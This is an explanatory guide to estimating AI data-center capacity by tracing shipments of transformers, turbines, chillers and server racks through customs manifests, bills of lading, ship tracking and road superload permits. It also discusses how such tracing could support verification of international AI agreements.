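# Tracing Deliveries of Transformers, Turbines and Server Racks to Data-Center Sites

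## What has to arrive at a data-center site, and what traces it leaves

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run around the clock, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that the industry usually measures data centers by the electricity they draw rather than their floor area. The sites now being built for artificial intelligence are very large by that measure. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of such sites, compares a one-gigawatt campus's demand to that of around a million American homes.

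Very little of the equipment comes from nearby. Transformers, gas turbines, cooling units and thousands of server racks come through ports, customs and public roads from factories that may be on another continent. These journeys leave documents, and the largest loads also cause traffic jams and make local news. Delivery tracing means collecting those traces, tying them to a named site, and using them to estimate how much capacity a company is building there and when it will run. It supplements satellite images and permits, the main sources for public databases. Most of the documented cases are American, because the United States publishes the cargo records of arriving ships and has most of the sites that outsiders have studied.

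### From the power line to the racks

A data-center site can draw electricity from the grid or generate its own, and many large sites do both. Grid power arrives on a high-voltage line at a substation on or beside the campus, where a large power transformer lowers the voltage. To generate power on site, the operator can burn natural gas in turbines. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because the generation sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that serves OpenAI, starts on power from its own gas plant and adds a grid connection as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

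Switchgear (the breakers and switches that route current and cut it off in a fault) then divides the supply among the buildings, and smaller transformers beside each hall lower the voltage again to a level the equipment can use. Batteries and diesel generators supply power during outages. The racks turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A liquid carries the heat from the chips and passes it to a water loop, and outdoor cooling equipment releases it to the air.

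The large power transformer is usually the heaviest single object in a project that relies on the grid. ABB (2018), an equipment maker that studied replacement designs for the US Department of Energy, uses the term for units of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. Multiplying the MVA rating by the power factor, which is close to one at a modern data center, gives megawatts, so a 100 MVA unit can supply a little under 100 MW. Such a unit is about as big as a small house, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), which Discount PDH reprints for engineering courses, gives a weight of roughly 100 to 400 tons. In August 2026 Maryland's highway agency warned drivers about one weighing 560,500 pounds, or 280 tons, as Clark reported in *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday* (2026). These transformers travel by ship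 or barge where possible, and then by special rail car or many-axled road trailer. *Hulking transformers prove a challenge for vulnerable grid*, from E&E News, explains that they often take roundabout routes because they are too bulky for many rail tunnels and haulers must keep them off inclines.

Gas turbines vary much more in size. Small ones, many adapted from jet engines, produce tens of megawatts each, and some arrive already mounted on truck trailers. The largest produce several hundred megawatts, weigh a few hundred tons, and travel much as transformers do, with the generator as a separate heavy load. Each turbine represents its nameplate capacity, which is its rated output under standard conditions, but it produces less on a hot day.

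Server racks are small by comparison. The NVL72, a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in a cabinet a little over two meters tall with a footprint of about half a square meter. It weighs roughly 3,000 pounds loaded. According to Epoch AI, its processors use more than 100 kW, about ten times the usual load of a rack in a data center without AI. Racks travel by air freight and in ordinary enclosed trucks, without special permits. It takes many hundreds of them to use 100 MW, the load that a single transformer at the low end of the large class can carry.

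The two main types of cooling unit are air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller is a long box, shaped like a shipping container, with rows of fans on top. It typically weighs ten to twenty tons, removes one or two megawatts of heat and arrives on a flatbed truck. A cooling tower, which evaporates water, removes far more heat and usually arrives in sections that crews assemble on site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A water-flow figure in a permit document gave almost exactly the same total.

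### IT power and facility power

A data center's "power" can mean either IT power or facility power, and each piece of equipment above relates to one or the other. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, including servers, network switches and storage. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In its 2025 introduction to the database, Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power. A campus with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs about 130 MW from its turbines or its grid connection.

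The ratio of facility power to IT power varies from site to site. Epoch AI lists one campus with 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. In July 2026 the 99 sites in its database had 15.7 GW of IT power in total, with facility power 20 to 50 percent higher. These ratios are for peak load. Companies more often publish power usage effectiveness (PUE), the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. PUE is lower because cooling draws the most power on hot summer days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09, which is too low to use for sizing a grid connection.

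Deliveries of transformers and turbines are evidence of a site's facility power, while deliveries of racks are evidence of its IT power. Cooling capacity falls between the two, because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. An observer who counts 130 MW of transformer capacity and reports 130 MW of computing overstates the computing by 30 percent, and by more if some of the transformers are spares.

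### The order of arrival

Sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power, some of it projected. Deliveries usually follow a rough order. Earthworks, foundations and building shells come first. The substation's transformers, or the turbines, arrive while the first halls are still going up. Switchgear and backup generators follow, then cooling units, and the racks come last.

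Epoch AI's notes on one multi-building site date the later steps in this sequence. On October 21, 2025, all the backup generators for the third building had been delivered, though crews were still installing them, and two cooling towers had their fans. By May 15, 2026, only minor work remained. Epoch AI estimated that the building began operating at the end of June, about eight months after the generators were there, and raised its figure for the site's IT power from 158 to 237 MW.

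The heavy electrical equipment arrives early because crews need power to fully test the equipment downstream, and because one substation or power plant may serve a whole campus. Companies open these campuses one building at a time, so a transformer delivered for the first hall can be in place for years before the last hall's servers arrive. At the campus with 288 MW of facility power, the on-site power plant looked complete while the sixth building still had no chillers.

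Servers arrive late in construction mainly because they are expensive. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. A company that took delivery a year early would leave most of its investment idle in a hall that could not yet cool it, while newer chips came on the market. Epoch AI assumes that chips are deployed only one quarter after they are sold. Part of that quarter goes to assembly and shipping, so racks may reach the site only weeks before they run.

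Shortages disrupt this sequence. The Compute Law Blog lists typical waits in 2026 of 80 to 128 weeks for a large transformer and 40 to 60 weeks for a large chiller. Developers have to order early, but a transformer can still arrive late and hold up a building that is otherwise ready. Some developers respond by running on turbines until the grid connection is complete, so the gas equipment arrives well before the main transformer.

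### Where each kind of equipment shows up

Four shipping terms recur in this subject. A bill of lading is the carrier's document for one shipment, and it lists the goods, their weight, the sender, the receiver and the route. A manifest lists all cargo aboard a ship, plane, train or truck, and the carrier files it with customs. The consignee is the receiver named on the bill of lading, and may be a freight forwarder or a bank rather than the final user. An HS code is the international tariff number for a class of traded products, such as transformers above a given size.

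Equipment leaves traces in several kinds of records besides customs papers. Very heavy loads need road permits, and highway agencies often warn drivers about them. Gas turbines and diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need air-quality permits. Epoch AI uses these permits to learn the number and size of a site's backup generators. Satellite images show equipment that stands outdoors. The table gives the usual pattern for an American site.

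| Equipment | Ship cargo records | Road notices and local news | Site permits | Supplier announcements | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Often, if it comes by sea | Often | Sometimes, in substation plans | Sometimes | Yes, in an open-air substation |
| Gas turbine | Often, if it comes by sea | Often for the largest, rarely for trailer units | Yes, in air permits | Often | Yes |
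| Switchgear and smaller transformers | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes, in electrical plans | Sometimes | In part |
| Backup diesel generators | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, in air permits | Sometimes | Yes, in rows beside the halls |
| Cooling units | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Server racks | Rarely, since most come by air or truck | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, without naming the site | No |

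Heavy equipment is the easiest to trace to a data-center site, while computing hardware, which accounts for most of the money, leaves the fewest public traces. In *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America counts $653 billion of US data-center equipment imports in 2025. Nearly $580 billion of that was computing hardware, in which the group includes cooling, and a little over $70 billion was power equipment such as transformers, switchgear and batteries. The coalition campaigns for tighter trade policy, and how much of the general trade in servers and batteries belongs to data centers is debatable, but the gap is too large for these doubts to reverse it. Because computing hardware is hard to trace, outsiders often estimate computing capacity from the power equipment around it.

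### Who traces deliveries, and why

Local reporters do much of this work without setting out to study data centers. In September 2026 the Pittsburgh television station WPXI covered a series of oversized loads for a new power plant and data center at Homer City, Pennsylvania. *Engineer explains how months-long data center delivery could impact traffic* (2026) warned of delays on three busy roads, and *Mega load trucks expected to disrupt traffic begin traveling on Wednesday* (2026) gave the starting point, the Armstrong Terminal, and a stretch of Route 22 along the way. This coverage gives an outside analyst an origin, a destination and a date, which is more than many customs records offer. The Maryland notice is less useful because it gives a precise weight but no destination, and it doesn't connect the transformer to a data center.

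Residents also have reasons besides traffic to watch deliveries. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, suggests that the public can use images to check whether companies comply with their permits. Deliveries can also help with this, most obviously when turbines arrive before the permit to run them. Epoch AI mentions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have used gas turbines before it had a permit to run them.

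Investors and suppliers want to know which projects are on schedule, since shortages of equipment and skilled labor threaten even prominent projects backed by big technology companies, as Martucci reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis sells them a data-center model that draws on satellite images. Researchers want to know how much computing there is in the world and who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that its database, the best public list, covered 46 percent of global AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Delivery records are one of the few kinds of evidence that might help to find the roughly half that is still missing.

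The most ambitious use is in arms control. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, which would need ways to catch violators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data analysis among ten methods. Governments would search import and export records for unexplained movements of critical hardware. A surge of high-performance chips into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities could use, would suggest an undeclared facility. The paper cites as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US program that checks, before and after shipment, whether exported defense equipment goes where the license specifies. It also notes that a country could evade the method by making chips domestically or using older ones. Governments would have an advantage over journalists because they hold their own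 customs data for air and land freight as well as for ships. But the method needs a reliable baseline of declared demand, and a slow build-up through many small orders would produce no surge.

Later work gives trade evidence a supporting role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes using the public statements and private documents of data-center suppliers to find hidden sites, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. It classes this method as supplementary, along with others that a determined state could evade or that cover too little on their own. Even so, a state that hid a data center underwater to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and so expose itself to informants there. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a rough proposal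 on the forum LessWrong modeled on anti-money-laundering work, would combine commercial shipping databases with permits, electricity data and satellite images. Its author calls the idea very raw and took the list of data sources from a chatbot.

How much power equipment helps in verifying an agreement depends on the size of the sites that must be found. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, which requires transformers or turbines that are hard to move unnoticed. They also cite an estimate of some 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, so a large power supply narrows the search but doesn't show what the site is for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become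 unworkable as violations require less computing. Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, which also leave fewer documents. Koopmanschap and Barten place more trust in tracking every new chip from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips.

A developer could violate one draft treaty without ordering a large transformer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts power supplies and cooling equipment as AI hardware, alongside the chips, but it would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. At the rate Scher and Thiergart give, 16 of those chips draw about 21 kW, and a single NVL72 rack exceeds the limit.

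## Finding a shipment in customs records

Ship cargo records are usually the best starting point for tracing imported power equipment, because many of them name both the sender and the receiver. Publicly available U.S. records cover only goods that arrive by sea, so they list few server racks. A search typically yields a maker, an importer, a weight and a date. Linking the shipment to a particular data center usually takes other evidence.

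### How ship manifests become public

The master of any ship that arrives in the United States from abroad with cargo must file a cargo declaration, Form 1302, with U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A statute in Title 19 of the U.S. Code makes much of this information public: the names and addresses of the importer and the foreign shipper, the general character of the cargo, the number of packages, the gross weight, the ship, the ports of loading and discharge, and the country of origin. It exempts classified information and shipments whose disclosure could lead to injury or property damage. The statute also covers aircraft manifests, but CBP's disclosure regulation covers only ships.

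Under that regulation, in the eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, accredited journalists may examine the manifests and copy everything on an arriving ship's cargo declaration. Other people may not examine them, but they can buy the data. Each day CBP compiles all the manifest transactions of the past 24 hours and sells them at production cost, as a single file or by subscription. The file's 22 fields include the bill of lading number, the container numbers and a description of the goods, but not their value or a tariff code.

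Importers can have CBP withhold their names and their suppliers' names for two years at a time without giving a reason. CBP receives about 5,040 confidentiality requests a year, according to an estimate in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's daily journal.

The public gets less information about departing ships. The regulation allows publication of the American shipper's name but not the foreign consignee's, which makes it harder to follow an American turbine to a data center abroad. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's proposed rule, *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* (2026), would make more export fields public and have the agency sell its data by secure file transfer instead of on CD-ROM. In August 2026 the regulation still specified CD-ROMs.

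Few researchers work from the daily files, which contain many spellings of the same company's name. Several firms buy the files, clean them and sell access to a searchable database. International Trade Today's *Manifest Confidentiality* names Panjiva, Datamyne and ImportGenius among the frequent users of manifest data. Descartes Datamyne's *Review Trade Data Options* advertises more than 60,000 new US import records a day, available 24 hours after the company receives them from CBP. In Kirchner's *CBP customs data*, a smaller seller puts the price of the government's files at about $100 a day, or some $36,000 a year, and the price of a year of its own cleaned data at $5,000 to $10,000.

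Communications Daily's *Manifest Confidentiality* reports that civil society groups also use these records to find forced labor in supply chains and violations of customs law. Tracing transformers is much the same work, because the investigator again has to connect a foreign factory to an American buyer that may prefer not to disclose the link.

### One bill of lading, field by field

A sample page from ImportGenius reproduces the record of a shipment of gas-engine generating sets from the Italian company AB Impianti to AB Energy USA, which reached the United States on September 12, 2025. The sets burn gas in piston engines to drive generators, and some data centers use them instead of turbines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inward manifest; information required; alternative forms* (2025) specifies what a carrier must enter in most of the record's fields.

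The bill of lading number is MLCWGOAH10018700. The first four letters always identify the company that issued the bill, here McLean Cargo Specialists. This is a house bill, which a freight forwarder or similar intermediary issues for one customer's goods. The page also gives the number of the master bill, which the ocean carrier issues and which can cover several house bills. When no intermediary is involved, the carrier issues one simple bill with the cargo details.

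The shipper is AB Impianti. Under the regulation, the shipper field on a house bill must name the foreign seller, manufacturer or a similar party, not a forwarder. On a master bill for consolidated cargo, a forwarder's name is enough, so the house bill is the better place to look for the maker.

The consignee is AB Energy USA, with an address in Houston. The regulation defines the consignee as the party to whom the cargo will be delivered in the United States, but that delivery can be to an importer's warehouse. The two companies' names suggest they belong to the same group. If so, the record shows a transfer within the group, and the customer who ordered the engines doesn't appear in it.

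The notify party, often a customs broker, is the company the carrier contacts about the cargo's arrival. It matters most when goods travel "to order" of a named party such as a bank, because the carrier must then list that party as consignee and put any other commercial contact on the bill, who may be the real buyer, in the notify field. The AB page shows no notify party.

The description is "reciprocating gas engine genset", with no model or power output. CBP requires either a precise description or a six-digit tariff number, and it rejects phrases such as "general cargo". But for a sealed container, the carrier may repeat what the shipper declared. The page also repeats the description for each of the shipment's 19 containers, so counting the lines would give 19 generators.

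Marks and numbers are the words and figures on the outside of the crates, which handlers use to match the crates to the paperwork. They can include a purchase order number, a project name or a destination, so this is the most useful field for tracing when it is filled in properly. Here it contains only the word "ADDRESS", repeated to appear 19 times. Marks are not among the 22 fields in the government's daily file, but ImportGenius has a column for them.

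The gross weight is 243,090 kg and the quantity is 31 packages. CBP counts the smallest outer packages, so a container with 10 pallets that hold 200 cartons counts as 200, and the package count is not the number of machines. Of the 19 containers, seven are flat racks or platforms without side walls, six have open tops and six are closed boxes. The heaviest parts probably traveled on the open ones and the accessories in the boxes. The page also gives dimensions, but 480 by 96 inches is the size of a forty-foot container, not an engine.

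The port of loading is Genoa and the ship is the Mexico Express. The page doesn't give the American port, but that is one of the 22 public fields, so another seller's copy of the record might include it. Federal Reserve economists Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues (2021) tested these records in *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* and found that the arrival date usually reflects when a shipment cleared customs, which can be days after the ship docked. Neither is the date the equipment reached a site.

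The AB record is good evidence that about 243 tonnes of gas-engine equipment arrived from a named supplier in September 2025. It doesn't show how many engines there were, how much power they produce, who bought them or where they went. Factories, hospitals and greenhouses also use engines like these, so linking the shipment to a data center would require another source, such as an air permit for the same number of engines.

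### The search in six steps

A search usually begins with the product. Searching by HS code narrows millions of records to a manageable number, and searching by product words finds records that have no code or the wrong one. The table lists the most useful codes. A kilovolt-ampere (kVA) is a thousandth of an MVA.

| Equipment | Main HS codes | Words to try |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA | 8504.23 | power transformer, oil immersed, MVA |
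| Dry-type transformers | 8504.34 above 500 kVA, 8504.33 from 16 to 500 kVA | dry type, cast resin |
| Gas turbines | 8411.82 above 5 MW, 8502.39 when shipped as a generating set | gas turbine, turbine package, model names such as LM2500 |
| Engine generating sets | 8502.20 for gas engines, 8502.13 for diesels above 375 kVA | genset, gen-set, gas engine |
| Chillers | 8418.69, sometimes 8415 | chiller, air cooled, water cooled |
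| Servers | Mainly 8471.50 | server, rack, processing unit |

The codes in a commercial database are often guesses by the company that sells it. Shippers don't have to state a code. Panjiva, the service that Flaaen and colleagues used, looks for one in the description and, if it finds none, assigns one with a text-processing program. Depending on the year, between 3.5 and 7.3 percent of the records still had no code. The AB record's page shows no code, so a search for 8502.20 alone could miss it.

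A correct code can still be too broad. The code for transformers above 10 MVA has no upper limit and includes units a tenth the size of a large power transformer. Turbines cause a different problem because a maker that ships the turbine and generator separately will use a different code for each.

Cargo descriptions may be getting better. The ocean carrier ONE asks its customers for plain language and an HS code of at least six digits. *CBP Cracking Down on Vague Cargo Descriptions*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that U.S. Customs and Border Protection has begun to notify filers about vague terms such as "parts" and "accessories". These terms matter here because large machines come with many crates of both.

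The second step is to search by maker. The shipper named on the bill is often a foreign factory or subsidiary rather than the brand in the news, so it helps to first list the manufacturer's legal entities, including spelling variants of their names. For example, a search for AB Energy as shipper would miss the Genoa shipment because the shipper was AB Impianti.

The next step is to search for the site. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and its name appears in permits, land deeds and tax agreements. The researcher searches both the consignee and notify fields for that name, the names of the main contractors and the site's street address. The best result is a consignee address that matches the construction site. The name fields are also worth searching for addresses, because filers sometimes type a street address there. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Improperly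 Formatted ACE Ocean Manifest Data Resulting in Release of Confidential Data* (2013) explains that CBP's filter then fails to recognize the company and publishes a name it should have withheld.

The fourth step is to read the marks on every promising record. Project names in the marks may be abbreviations or internal code names. The same purchase order number on several bills can connect a transformer to the radiators and control cabinets that arrived on other ships. A mark that names a place is stronger evidence of the destination than an importer's address, because the shipper put it there to get the crate to the right place.

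The researcher then removes duplicates. A database may contain a house bill and its master bill as separate records, and adding them together counts the same cargo twice. For the AB shipment, that would turn 243 tonnes into 486. Comparing container numbers, ship, voyage and weight usually reveals the overlap. Flaaen and colleagues found a small share of records that had the same bill number as another record, sometimes differing only in arrival date. A shared number doesn't prove duplication, since a company may reuse one after three years. Similar records may also describe separate cargo, because a maker can send two identical transformers on the same ship.

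The last step is to compare the shipment's weight with the maker's data sheet. Suppose the sheet for the AB engines gave 30 tonnes for an engine with its generator. The shipment could then contain at most eight sets, and probably fewer, because radiators, exhaust parts and control cabinets also count toward the 243 tonnes. If each set produced 3 MW, the upper limit would be 24 MW. The calculation can't confirm the number of engines, but it can rule out an inflated claim. For a large transformer, the right figure is the transport weight, which can be much lower than the weight in service because makers usually remove the oil and external fittings before shipping.

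### Starting from the maker or from the site

Searching by maker before site, as in the order above, is useful for finding data centers that nobody has listed yet. Relatively few companies make large transformers and turbines, their names change slowly, and a list of everything they ship to the United States will include equipment for unknown projects. The list can also show whether a maker's total deliveries are rising. But most entries will be unrelated to data centers, because utilities and factories buy the same machines. When the consignee is the maker's own American subsidiary, the records may not show where the equipment went after it reached the port.

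Starting from the site makes more sense when the question is about one known campus. There are only a few names to check, and a match is much stronger evidence than a shipment from a likely maker. But a failed search proves very little, because the contractor may have imported the equipment under its own name, a forwarder may be listed as consignee, or the transformer may have come from an American factory and never passed through customs.

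Two findings by Flaaen and colleagues support searching for the importer as well as the maker. In 2021, 34 percent of US import records had no identifiable shipper, while 17 percent had no identifiable consignee, so a search for the maker would miss many records that a search for the importer could find. They also found that more than 60 percent of American consignees had only one foreign shipper. A newly formed project company with a single import record may have no others to find, while a big contractor could have hundreds for many different sites.

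The two approaches work best together. A search by manufacturer produces a list of importers, which the researcher checks against the contractors and project companies named in permits. A match can provide new search terms, such as a subsidiary's name or a purchase order number, for finding the rest of the equipment.

### A transformer record that leads elsewhere

A product search can turn up shipments like the one on another ImportGenius sample page, which lists 40 cases of dry-type transformers that Sunten Electric shipped from the Chinese port of Chiwan aboard the MSC Rita. The shipment filled 12 containers and weighed 270,226 kg. Dry-type transformers use air and solid insulation instead of oil, and data centers often install them indoors, close to the equipment they supply.

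In this case the shipper did state tariff codes, including 8504.34, so a search like the one described above would find the record. The description also contains 8504.33, the code for smaller units, so it's unclear how many of the transformers exceeded 500 kVA. The cases weigh about 6.8 tonnes on average, which is plausible for a unit of two or three MVA if each case held one transformer.

The piece count shows that the shipment can't be one large grid transformer, since it consists of 40 cases of dry-type units. The total weight alone would be misleading, because 270 tonnes is slightly more than the weight of the single transformer in Maryland's traffic warning, about 254 tonnes.

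The consignee, Tubos de Acero de Mexico ("steel tubes of Mexico"), and the date, February 18, 2010, rule out a connection with today's AI data centers. The address on the page is in Newark, New Jersey, which leaves open whether the transformers stayed in the United States or went on to a factory in Mexico. The marks field doesn't help, because it reads "no marks". The seal number is also doubtful, because many containers have the same one, 1234567, which looks like something a clerk typed to fill the space.

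The Sunten record identifies the product better than the AB record does, with a type, a minimum size and tariff codes. It also names a receiver that appears to be an independent customer. Neither record shows where the equipment went into service. To trace it from the port to a site, a researcher would need a permit, a supplier's announcement or evidence of road transport.

### What the Federal Reserve study found

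Flaaen and colleagues compared the Panjiva records with official figures to test whether economists could rely on bills of lading. Between 2009 and 2021, the number of containers in the records closely tracked the Census Bureau's value for containerized imports. The totals for individual ports were also close. For Savannah in 2019, the records gave 2.20 million twenty-foot container equivalents, and the port reported 2.22 million. Apart from withheld names, the records appear to contain nearly all the container traffic that arrives by sea. The comparison is weaker evidence for the heaviest transformers and turbines, which don't fit in containers.

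Customs records are also available sooner than official statistics. Records for a given day were reasonably complete within 10 to 14 days, while official monthly statistics came out more than 30 days after the month ended. A two-week delay is short enough for someone following a construction project to use the record before the equipment is running. Because the records are dated by day, they also show events that monthly totals obscure. When India announced its national lockdown on March 24, 2020, its recorded exports to the United States fell at once, and American imports from India fell about four weeks later.

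The study also found that most trading relationships are irregular. Among pairs of companies that had traded in the previous year, 47 percent traded in only one or two months of 2019, and just 5 percent traded every month. Data-center deliveries fit this pattern because a site needs its main transformers only once. A one-off shipment to a company with no history of imports is therefore a reason to look closer, but such shipments are too common to be strong evidence by themselves.

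Other results are less encouraging for tracing. Eight of the ten largest consignees in 2020 were freight and logistics companies. Over 60 percent of the records gave no value for the goods, and most of the values given were Panjiva's estimates from average prices. A single record can also cover many products. The detailed analysis covers furniture partly because it rarely travels by air, and avoids semiconductors because they often do. The tests support using the records to measure and date trade by sea and to identify trading partners, but they did not examine whether the records can show where goods went after leaving the port.

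### Why official statistics rest on another form

Anyone can also search detailed US import statistics for free in DataWeb, a tool run by the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The Census Bureau bases these statistics on the entry summary, Form 7501, which the importer usually files after CBP has released the goods. It doesn't use bills of lading because, as USITC's *Can I get bills of lading data from DataWeb?* explains, the documents customs uses to release cargo lack the detail that official statistics need.

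Customs entry papers contain much of what a manifest lacks. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs regulations, they must include the tariff number, the total value and the street address where the goods will be delivered. That address would often show which site a transformer was for. But the public disclosure rules apply to manifests, not entry papers, and the published statistics combine many importers' shipments without naming the importers.

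The statistics are still useful for checking bills of lading. They cover air and land freight as well as sea freight, and their tariff codes come from importers, who are legally responsible for them. If a researcher finds 30 large transformers from one country in a month's bills of lading and the official count is 20, some of the records are probably duplicates or have the wrong code. If the official count is 60, the researcher has missed half the imports.

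### Records from other countries

Records from the exporting country can fill some of the gaps. In 2021, Panjiva's collection covered 17 countries: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India, China, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and ten others in Central and South America. Foreign records can be better than American ones. Flaaen and colleagues note that some include the value of the goods, names that American law would allow a company to hide, and trade that doesn't move by ship.

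The exporting country's customs record is most useful when the American record omits the consignee. Suppose a transformer leaves India and the importer has had CBP withhold its name. The Indian record may name the buyer, and the researcher can match the two records by product, weight, ship and date. The Indian record also gives earlier notice, by about four weeks if the journey takes as long as those in the lockdown example. Equipment that crosses from Mexico by truck has no American ship record, and a Mexican export record may be the only customs document an outsider can buy.

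Coverage varies by country, and records can become unavailable. Chinese records of exports to the United States are not available after March 2018, which Flaaen and colleagues link to trade tensions at the time. The 17 countries did not include South Korea, Germany or Taiwan, major sources of transformers, turbines and servers respectively. They also did not include Italy, so that collection would have had no second record of the engines that left Genoa. Descartes Datamyne now advertises data on 170 countries, but a buyer should check whether each country's data includes records of individual shipments, because monthly trade totals are no substitute.

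## Following oversized loads by ship, barge, rail and road

American customs records usually end at the port, but a transformer or turbine part that weighs a hundred tons or more still has to get to the site. Each stage leaves a different kind of record. Ships and towboats broadcast their positions, and state highway departments keep the permit files for the heaviest road loads, but railroads publish very little. The road stage is the most useful for tracing because it usually ends at the site's gate.

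### By ship and barge

Cargo ships on international voyages carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's name, position, course and speed every few seconds so that other ships can avoid it. Shore stations and satellites receive the signals, and websites such as MarineTraffic show the ships' positions on a map. Recent positions are usually free, and older ones cost money. The crew also enters a destination, but it may be abbreviated or left over from the last voyage.

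The bill of lading names the ship, so a researcher who has found a promising record can trace the voyage. The ship's track shows where it berthed and when, which may be days before the date in the customs record. The track doesn't show what was on board, so the researcher needs the bill of lading, a photograph of the deck or a port notice to identify the cargo. Many ports publish lists of expected ships, and some advertise their heaviest lifts to attract similar business. Developers occasionally announce arrivals too, as Fermi America has done for its Texas campus.

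Barges are harder to follow because most have no engine or transponder. The signal comes from the towboat, which may push a dozen barges for different customers and drop them off along the way. Lock records can help track them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the locks on the main inland rivers, posts the name, direction and barge count of the towboats at each lock. A towboat that goes a long way upriver with one or two barges and stops at a dock with a heavy crane is worth investigating.

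*Superload Delivery Delayed by One Day* (2026), a report by the local radio station WDAD, traced turbine parts for Homer City, the Pennsylvania power plant and data-center project, from a GE Vernova factory in Belfort, France, across the Atlantic to Mobile, Alabama. The customs record would show that Gulf of Mexico port, far from the site. According to the station, the parts then went north by the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway and the Mississippi, Ohio and Allegheny rivers. That list is doubtful, because a barge going north from Mobile on that waterway reaches the Ohio by the Tennessee River and doesn't touch the Mississippi. Either the station named the wrong river or some barges took another route, so anyone looking for the towboats would have to check both routes.

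### By rail

Railroads carry heavy machines on special cars. A depressed-center flatcar has a low deck between its wheels so that tall cargo fits under bridges. The heaviest transformers travel on Schnabel cars, which come in two halves with arms that grip the transformer at each end, so that the transformer becomes the middle of the car. The arms spread the weight over many axles. North America has few Schnabel cars, and each has its own code and number painted on the side.

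A railroad has to check the bridges, tunnels and curves on the route before it accepts an oversized load. But most railroads are private companies, and they don't have to publish the results or announce when the train will run. Only customers can use their systems for locating cars. The best evidence often comes from rail enthusiasts, whose photographs can show the car's number, the place and the date. Many sites have no track of their own, so the transformer has to finish the trip on a road trailer, and the hauler needs a road permit.

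### Road permits and how to get them

On American interstate highways, a truck and its cargo can normally weigh up to 80,000 pounds. A heavier load that can't reasonably be divided needs a state permit. The largest loads, called superloads, need an individual permit and a checked route. Pennsylvania's threshold for a superload is 201,000 pounds, 160 feet in length or 16 feet in width. Each state on the route issues its own permit, and counties and towns may require others for the roads they own.

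The hauler's application describes the cargo and the vehicle, including the number of axles, the distance between them and the weight on each. It also lists the starting point, destination and proposed roads. Engineers then use the axle weights and spacing to check whether every bridge on the route can carry the load. Spreading the weight over more axles and a greater length reduces the strain on a bridge, so a compact machine may travel on a 200-foot trailer. If a bridge still fails the check, the hauler can take another road or lay a temporary structure over the weak span.

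Willie Sanford, an engineer with the hauler, Edwards Moving and Rigging, told WPXI in early September 2026 that the company had spent seven or eight months working with bridge engineers and the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) on how to configure each trailer to cross the bridges on the way to Homer City. According to WDAD's *More Information Released on Deliveries to Be Made to Homer City* (2026), crews would install "bridge jumpers" as each load approached a bridge and use bucket trucks to lift wires, traffic signals and trees out of the way.

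A permit and its attachments are better evidence than a news report because the hauler must give accurate weights and dimensions to get approval. They are less reliable for ownership, since the permit belongs to the hauler and may not name the company that will use the machine. Researchers can request these records under a state's public-records law, such as Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know Law, which is open to any legal resident of the United States. A good request names the hauler, the period and the destination county, and covers the axle diagrams and bridge studies as well as the permits.

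The agency has five business days to reply and can extend that by 30 days, so a request is too slow for a convoy already on the road. It is mainly useful for checking weights and routes afterward, though an early request may reveal a move still being planned. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger infrastructure. Rules vary by state, and Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, guarantees access only to its own citizens and news organizations that serve the state.

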